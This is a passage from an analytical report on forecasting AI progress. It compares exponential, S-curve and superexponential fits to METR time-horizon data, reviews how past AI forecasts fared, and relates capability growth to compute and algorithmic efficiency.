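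The failure is less clear than Alexander suggests, because METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. That change alone raised GPT-5's score from 137 to 214 minutes. Raising the plateau by the same factor puts it at about 5.6 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) but outside the one for Mythos Preview.

The long-run exponential also did badly on the same test. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes gives 6.5 hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which is 1.1 doublings above the rescaled plateau and 0.9 doublings above the exponential. This result is therefore nearly as strong evidence against the exponential, which the paper had criticised, as against the S-curve. It fits the faster trend since 2024 better than either.

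The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and METR's chart ended before then. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart's last point was Mythos in May and that METR could get no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Other evidence from after July points to continued growth. The best ECI score was still rising at about 14 points a year in September, and in November METR found some capabilities improving exponentially on its new, longer tasks.

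None of this quite refutes the two-part model, because the model doesn't predict that growth will stop immediately. It puts reasoning at half its ceiling in June 2026 and base ability already past its midpoint, so each could at most double once more, which leaves fewer than two further doublings of the horizon. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach that limit by early 2027.

The paper later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and doesn't mention the later scores. It adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

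### Which years to fit

Forecasts can differ by years even among people who agree that growth is exponential. METR's time horizons double about every 207 days when the fit includes all its models from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days when it starts in 2023, and every 89 days when it starts in 2024. From 16 hours in the spring of 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in the spring of 2030 at the slowest of these rates and at the end of 2027 at the fastest.

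A short window shows a real change of pace sooner, but errors in the latest scores affect it more. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even if the newest horizons were double their true values, correcting them would lengthen the doubling time only from 89 days to about 100.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four data series, used them to predict the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve fits best in hindsight, because an overly flexible curve tends to predict badly. In three of the series (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one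 for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

The fourth series came from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted these scores best, but Epoch had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so it may have missed a bend.

If there was a break in 2024, a line through all the data since 2019 averages two different speeds and describes neither period well. That favours the shorter windows, as long as the conditions that produced the faster pace persist. Epoch also warns that several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so it can't determine a precise growth rate. None of its eight curves had a ceiling, so the analysis shows that progress sped up but not whether it will level off.

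### Which curve to fit

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates each AI system's ability with item response theory, the method behind the ECI. It then fits four shapes to ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; two accelerating curves; and an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. With data up to GPT-5.2, all four fitted about equally well.

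The forecasts differed greatly. On average, the straight line reached a horizon of one month in September 2028, and the faster of the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027. They reached a horizon of 125 years, which the author takes as a possible threshold for fully automated coding, in July 2032 and December 2029 respectively. The S-curve almost never reached either level.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that the alternatives would probably fit worse once the analysis went back to 2019. The author added the older AI models, and the four curves still fit almost equally well. The early data have a visible kink, which none of the smooth curves fits well.

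Four horizons from this report's first table illustrate the problem. Each curve below passes through Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and through GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025.

| Curve | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by METR | 60 minutes | 214 minutes | |
| Steady doubling since GPT-4, every 4.6 months | 116 | 289 | end of 2028 |
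| Steady doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every 3.3 months | 60 | 208 | early 2028 |
| The same, with a ceiling of 160 hours | 60 | 212 | never |
| Since GPT-4, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 69 | 201 | May 2027 |

The last three curves are within 15% of every horizon they cover, a gap much smaller than METR's error bars. Yet one of them reaches a horizon of one working year within 15 months of Opus 4.6, and another never reaches it.

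### A curve that reaches infinity

The curve in the last row was one of the options in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues in April 2025. If the next doubling takes *d* months and each one after it takes 10% less time, then *n* doublings take

10*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However many doublings follow, their total time never exceeds ten times the length of the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Ordinary exponential growth at the same initial pace would have produced ten doublings by then, about a thousandfold increase.

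That summer, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that it came with little justification for this particular shape and matched METR's earlier data poorly when run backwards. The formula also has the awkward property that the final date doesn't depend on today's horizon, because all the doublings to infinity fit inside the same 10*d* months. An AI system with a horizon of one second would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of ten hours, if both had the same doubling time.

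The authors worked with titotal on the critique, accepted some of his technical points and revised the model, but they continued to defend superexponential growth as a serious possibility. They argue mainly on conceptual grounds that someone who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier than early ones. They also argue that an AI system that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the doubling time would have to shrink before AI reached that point.

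This argument makes shrinking doubling times more likely, but only for someone who already expects AI to match humans on tasks of every length. It gives no reason to choose 10% over 3% or 20%, or to expect the shrinking to begin at a particular time. As the table shows, the 10% curve fits the scores since 2023 well, which weakens the objection that it conflicts with the data, at least for that period. But a single change of pace in 2024 or 2025 fits them equally well and requires no further acceleration. The LessWrong re-analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

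### How trends in other technologies have held up

When one series can't settle the matter, forecasters can ask how similar trends have fared elsewhere. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and Japanese beer. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

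*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Each year the log cost *y* changes by an average amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock *n* with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent, so if a technology falls behind its old trend line, the forecast starts from the latest value and doesn't assume the technology will catch up. For AI, this would mean projecting from the newest AI model's horizon rather than from the line fitted through all the older ones. Farmer and Lafond found that this method forecasts better than the fixed line, especially over short periods, though with AI it would also carry any measurement error in the latest score into the forecast.

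The model also predicts how wrong its own forecasts will be. With *m* yearly changes to learn from and τ years to look ahead, the expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast and shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record.

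Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each year in the data, using only the five preceding yearly changes. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecasting period as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Allowing the shocks in successive years to be correlated closed the gap. Forecasts also improved as the record used to make them grew from 4 to 16 years, which suggests that the trends were reasonably stable.

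Their example is the price of solar modules, which fell by about 10% a year over 33 years (μ = −0.10, *K* = 0.15), to $0.82 per watt in 2013. For a 2030 forecast, τ is 17, so τ + τ²/*m* = 17 + 8.8 = 25.8. Multiplying by *K*² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.76 in log price, which the correction for correlated shocks raises to 1.03. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15, and the range within two standard deviations is $0.02 to $1.18. The chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is about 5%. With five years of data instead of 33, the formula gives a typical error 2.3 times as large.

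A similar calculation for AI shows how wide the range of a forecast might be. With seven years of time-horizon data, a three-year forecast has a typical error of 2.5 × *K*. Nobody knows *K* for AI capabilities, but Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, with *K* roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For a horizon that doubles every seven months, *K* would be about 0.9, and the typical error after three years would be 3.4 doublings, compared with expected growth of 5.1 doublings. The range within one typical error of the expected growth runs from a threefold increase to a 360-fold one.

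This applies their result well outside the range of their data. Time horizons are test scores, not costs, and even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, improved more slowly than time horizons have. Still, the result suggests that a trend can be the best central forecast and yet a poor guide to any particular date.

The sample may also make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear power, which became more expensive. They tested for a fall over the full record, including the years they then forecast, so a technology that improved for a decade and then stalled could be excluded. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied when forecasting more than about 11 years ahead, though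 few records were long enough to test this.

### Does a better law help?

Under Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond use, cost falls exponentially with time. Its main rival is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these and other rules on a similar set of technologies. They concluded, in a passage that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, that Wright's law forecasts best but that "Moore's law is not far behind".

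The near-tie arises because when production grows exponentially, cumulative production does too, and Wright's law then also predicts an exponential fall in cost over time. The laws' predictions diverge only when the growth rate of production changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors are usually in the same direction and of similar size. Checking a trend in time against a trend in production may therefore provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

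### When forecasters expected the bend too soon, and when it came

Alexander's hall of fame collects cases in which experts kept predicting a levelling off that didn't arrive. He gives second place to the solar installation forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook, which the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted against what happened. According to Astral Codex Ten, each edition had installations flattening or even falling slightly, but they kept growing at the same rate each year. The agency presents these projections as scenarios based on government policies, not as predictions, which excuses some of the error. Still, a forecaster who misses in the same direction year after year has good reason to change the method.

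A third example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates, which repeatedly showed falling rates stabilising in countries where they kept falling. South Korea's rate may now have levelled off, so the UN could be right that it would follow an S-curve, but the levelling off would have come many years later than projected.

Alexander picked these cases because the sceptics were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often sceptics are wrong. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

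Alexander includes one trend that did level off, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, because each time one type of engine reached its limits, a faster one replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. An engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engines. But the record also stopped rising because no government or company saw enough reason to pay for a faster replacement, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier speeds.

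Airspeed followed the pattern that Ge and colleagues propose for AI, a series of S-curves that looks like continuous growth until no new curve begins. In their view, the forecast depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and they write that only knowledge of the field can answer that.

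## Who has forecast AI better, those who extended trends or those who doubted them?

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model it had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Extending the trend by a year gives a forecast of about 3.3 hours for February 2026 (60 minutes × 2^(12/7)). METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, and anyone who had expected growth to slow would have missed by more.

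The size of the miss is uncertain. A few weeks earlier, METR had changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and, by Cotra's figures, Opus 4.5's by 11%. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is also very wide. If the true value was at the bottom of that interval, 5.3 hours, and the new tasks inflated it as much as they did GPT-5's, Opus 4.6 would have scored about 3.4 hours on the old suite, which is on the trend line. Under less extreme assumptions, the forecast was too low.

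A miss of two doublings is normal for a trend this fast. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, a one-year forecast based on six years of data typically misses by about 1.8 doublings, if AI progress is as erratic as progress in the fast-improving technologies they studied. The forecast also depended on which years were used to fit the trend. METR's original paper also gave a doubling time of 118 days for models released since 2024, which would have predicted a time horizon of 8.5 hours, well inside the interval.

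### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt published the results of a contest he had organised to forecast AI performance on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, of which the best model then solved about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The forecasters expected models to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. A Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022. MATH was only a few months old at the time of the contest, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend.

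The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were experts on the topics in question, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

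| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the probability one group gave an outcome by the probability the other group gave it shows how strongly that outcome favours the first group. The olympiad result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. All four questions depended on how fast large language models would improve, so together they favour the experts by little more than a single question does, which is between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent.

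Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The superforecasters came closer on both questions because they were more cautious, though the same caution had made their AI forecasts less accurate.

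The Institute also tested two mechanical rules, one that extended the current trend and one that predicted no change. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Predicting no change also did well, so the result is weaker evidence for extrapolating trends than it seems. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

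The Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, whose forecasts of benchmark progress have also tended to be too low.

### A one-year test with 421 forecasters

In a survey around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the actual results. The starting scores below include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

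| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human reference = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
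| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Predicting no change, a crude way of expecting a levelling off, would have been less accurate than the median forecast on all five benchmarks. The difference was small on SWE-bench Verified, where predicting no change would have been off by 9 points and the median forecast was off by 7. On public concern, predicting no change would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

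Forecasters' reasons help explain the two largest underestimates. On Cybench, some ignored the existing trend and argued from how hard the tasks looked, while others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores. On revenue, many extended the trend, assuming two- to threefold annual growth, but they started from an OpenAI figure that was several months old. Even with the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so the growth rate they assumed was also too low.

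The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This half made bolder forecasts than the others on FrontierMath, for example. Across the whole survey, those who expected this later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

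### Forecasts that were too high

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained numerical predictions for the rest of that year, and two of its authors graded them the following February. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of events in the scenario took about a year and a half. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which they consider less central.

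The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the authors count 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, as the best result, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives higher scores, 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. These probably come from letting a model attempt each problem several times and pick its best answer. Epoch AI's figure for the end of the year, 80.9%, was still below 85%.

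Time horizons, measured at 80% success, grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph. That is the fair grade for what readers saw, but the graph was faulty. Horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the underlying model, which is the fair grade for the method. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the scenario predicted.

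The forecasters also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. That judgement soon looked out of date. In the scenario, AI makes research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9 on one index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. The two figures are close, though they measure slightly different things.

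The authors later raised the overall estimate above 65%. One of them wrote, in reply to a post on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than in February and that valuation had roughly caught up with it.

By the time *AI 2027* came out, its scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecasts. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the authors saw about a one in five chance of even faster progress. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace therefore does not count heavily against their actual forecasts.

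Deadlines for driverless cars were much further off. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in ride-hailing fleets by 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but Tesla didn't open its first robotaxi service, a small one in Austin, until 2025. These were company targets, not extensions of a measured trend, and the companies had reasons to sound confident. They still show how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a product that almost never fails. METR's data can't measure that level of reliability.

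Anthropic has made a similar prediction, not yet resolved, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* tried to define the prediction precisely enough to test and gave it a probability of about 6%.

### What the doubters predicted

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the leading time horizon has since grown from minutes to many hours. Marcus wrote in 2026 that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, or making models larger and training them on more data. He thinks much of the recent progress comes from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work.

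Epoch AI's figures give this reading some support, since models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast on the ECI as the best models overall. But reasoning training is a way of training neural networks, so it doesn't fit neatly into Marcus's account. His narrower claim also wouldn't have helped anyone in 2022 foresee how fast AI would improve. The essay gave no date or score for the wall, so we can't grade it as a forecast.

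*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 LessWrong post, objected that METR's trend line rested on few data points and combined two kinds of model, an older kind that had stalled at tasks of a few minutes and the newer reasoning models. Even taken at face value, the post argued, the line reached month-long tasks only between late 2028 and early 2031, too late for the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. To get earlier dates, forecasters had to assume that AI would speed up AI research, and the author thought this would convince only people who already believed that the current approach leads to human-level AI.

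In the comments, the author wrote that progress seemed to have been slowing for a couple of years and would stall if that continued. Asked what evidence would change this view, the author listed several things, including METR's results holding up. In 2026, a note appeared at the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!"

The note doesn't specify which claim was wrong, but later measurements clearly contradict the claim of a slowdown. METR's findings at Anthropic also count against the dismissal of faster research. The author's estimate for human-level AI, between about 2030 and 2040, can't be judged yet.

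Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (May 2025) made a more moderate critique. It accepted METR's trend but denied that the trend implied human-level AI within five years, because the tasks were tidy and technical, unlike most jobs. The rise in horizons since then doesn't affect that argument. The post also claimed that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That claim has held up poorly, because horizons have grown about twice as fast as the seven-month trend.

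### Forecasters who changed their minds

Ajeya Cotra had underestimated AI before 2026 while extending trends. Her 2020 model of when AI would transform the world combined trends in spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading post, Alexander finds that she was close on the first two but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain.

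The sceptical blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the model depended on one or two parameters that were little more than guesses. Alexander thinks the warning was right, although Nostalgebraist had focused on Moore's law and the large error was elsewhere. Correcting that error, however, made the forecast dates earlier.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by December, relying largely on a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles twice a year. METR's 118-day doubling time would have given 43 hours, and 2025's faster pace of one doubling every three and a half months would have given 54 hours. After seeing Opus 4.6's score, she concluded that the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven years. She raised her guess to over 100 hours, provided a horizon that long could be measured.

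Another of her forecasts simply extended a trend. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the best ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 over 2026, close to its recent pace of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by the autumn, so the forecast looks about right.

She also chose ten tasks for 2026, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. AI systems had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, and probably a third, producing a simple visual novel. They had arguably managed the harder task in research mathematics, but none had organised a wedding or made a film fit for a festival.

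Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of December, so three or four by mid-August is somewhat ahead of schedule. She also notes that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

Other specialists have revised in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes its revision partly to two models, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, that had far exceeded expectations. The post forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, though only for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR found at Anthropic.

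Daniel Kokotajlo follows the data closely, but his forecasts have moved both later and earlier. While he was writing *AI 2027*, his median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. By February 2026 he didn't expect the full automation of coding, a step he places before the explosion, until 2029. In November he again expected the explosion in 2027.

### How much weight the record can bear

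Over a year or so, people who extended trends in benchmark scores have done better than people who expected progress to stall. Forecasts based on trends have been both too high and too low, while predictions of a stall have so far all been too low. But most of these forecasts covered only about a year, and even the olympiad forecast covered only three. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, with seven years of data, the typical error five years ahead is nearly three times the error one year ahead. We should also expect extrapolation to be accurate over a year if progress follows an S-curve that is still far from its ceiling.

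The forecasts aren't a fair sample of both views. People who extend trends give numbers that others can check, while many doubters name no date or score, so far more extrapolations than doubts have been graded. Several forecasters also graded their own forecasts. The results aren't independent, because reasoning models raised scores on many benchmarks at once, so ten forecasts that were too low may all have missed the same development.

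Counting hits can mislead too. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48% if partial hits don't count. Whether that rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were, which the count doesn't measure.

People sometimes disagree about whether a forecast came true. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters at forecasting. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that runs a team of superforecasters, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that on questions taken from prediction markets, the test gives forecasters the current market price, and that no human or machine had beaten that price after allowing for the number of entrants. The models' parity with superforecasters may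 therefore show only that both can copy a price.

### From test scores to effects on society

Forecasters who predicted benchmark scores well have been less reliable about what AI would do outside the tests. AI Digest's respondents were nearly exact on FrontierMath, but they predicted just over half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The new rating is OpenAI's judgement of what its models could do and doesn't show that they have caused harm.

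Kokotajlo's much-praised 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* similarly underestimated how fast the technology would improve and overestimated how quickly it would affect society. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not appeared by April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten.

*AI 2027* did better on whether people would use assistants that can operate a computer. It correctly predicted that these assistants would struggle to find users in mid-2025. It treated what they could do in a demonstration separately from whether people would rely on them.

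The 2022 tournament comes closest to directly testing whether short-term accuracy is related to judgements of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various existential risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The olympiad result therefore counts against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but it doesn't establish that people who were more worried about extinction were right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

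## What drives the trend, and will the causes last?

In his argument from Lindy's law, Scott Alexander makes an exception for anyone who understands the process behind a trend well enough to work out when it will hit a limit. For AI, this means finding out what developers put into their models and how long they can keep adding more. If time horizons grow because developers multiply their computing power every year, budgets and building plans for data centres are evidence about where the curve will go next. This evidence might justify extending the curve further than its past record alone would, or expecting it to bend years before test scores show a change.

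This works only if the forecaster gets the sizes of the causes roughly right. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast went wrong mainly because she greatly underestimated one of them, algorithmic progress.

### The inputs and their nearest limits

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same score with half the compute. Effective compute is the product of the two. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need chips. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

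In the table below, the growth rates for compute, algorithms and staff come from Whitfill and colleagues. The figures for AI agents come from OpenAI's November data, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold a year | growth in OpenAI's planned compute slows around 2028 |
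| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3.5-fold a year | ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes chips |
| Human researchers | 1.6-fold a year (all staff at OpenAI) | the supply of skilled people |
| Working time of AI agents | up 11-fold per OpenAI researcher | cost, about $2,400 a day for the median researcher |
| Money | revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI up 4.8-fold in 2025 | investors' patience, then the size of the economy |
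| Data | no agreed measure | the stock of human text, and of problems that a program can mark |
| Power | roughly follows the number of chips | years of waiting for power stations and grid connections |

The figure for algorithms is the least certain, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. To get it, Whitfill and colleagues work out how fast effective compute must have grown to produce METR's trend, then subtract the growth in training compute.

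Several of the other limits depend on money. A budget of $20 billion that tripled every year would pass $4.8 trillion after five years, or about 4% of current annual world output. Spending has to slow well before then, after which compute can grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper. Rising revenue has postponed the problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd attributes the recent speed-up in AI revenue to Anthropic and suspects that Anthropic's growth will fall back to the industry's pace now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

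Even a company with unlimited money has to wait for buildings and electricity. Whitfill and colleagues cite another Epoch AI analysis, in which Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho expect compute growth to slow because lead times are getting longer. None of these limits seems to be holding back progress yet, at least at Anthropic, where METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would do so over the next 12 months. METR added, in a passage Zvi quotes, that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in this assessment.

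### The main cause has changed at least twice

A capability trend can stay steady while its cause changes. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, which tracks the quality of pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text). According to Zvi's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from later stages of training, especially the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a large gain by GPT-6.2.

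These data partly fit the two-part S-curve of Ge and colleagues, in which base models were already past their midpoint in November 2024 and only reasoning kept the total growing. The long flat stretch fits, but the improvement since GPT-5.3 does not, because base ability should have been levelling off by then. However, the measure misses everything after pretraining, OpenAI admits that it used little held-out text, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

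Reasoning models also benefited from rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute, which can't last. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At first this took up a small share of the compute budget, so developers could increase it much faster than the budget. If reinforcement learning starts at 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 4.5-fold, it makes up more than half of the total after three years. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that measured a doubling time of about three and a half months in the newer data, predicts a slowdown for this reason and sketches a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The ECI showed no such slowdown up to September.

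### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues turn the idea that compute drives progress into a formula. They begin with two observations about 2019 to 2025: time horizons grew at a constant exponential rate, and so did the compute that companies spent on research and training. Two assumptions connect these observations. One is that a model's time horizon *Y* depends only on its effective compute:

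*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *F* can be any smooth function. The other assumption, which comes from the economics of innovation, is about how fast algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is the compute spent on experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

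growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

If a company halves the growth rate of its experimental compute, algorithmic progress eventually slows to half its former rate too. This takes only months because compute has been growing so quickly.

Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth of the horizon is then γ times the growth of effective compute, and if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, we get

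growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Both growth rates were constant from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. Compute counts twice in this argument because developers use it both to train bigger models and to run the experiments that make models more efficient.

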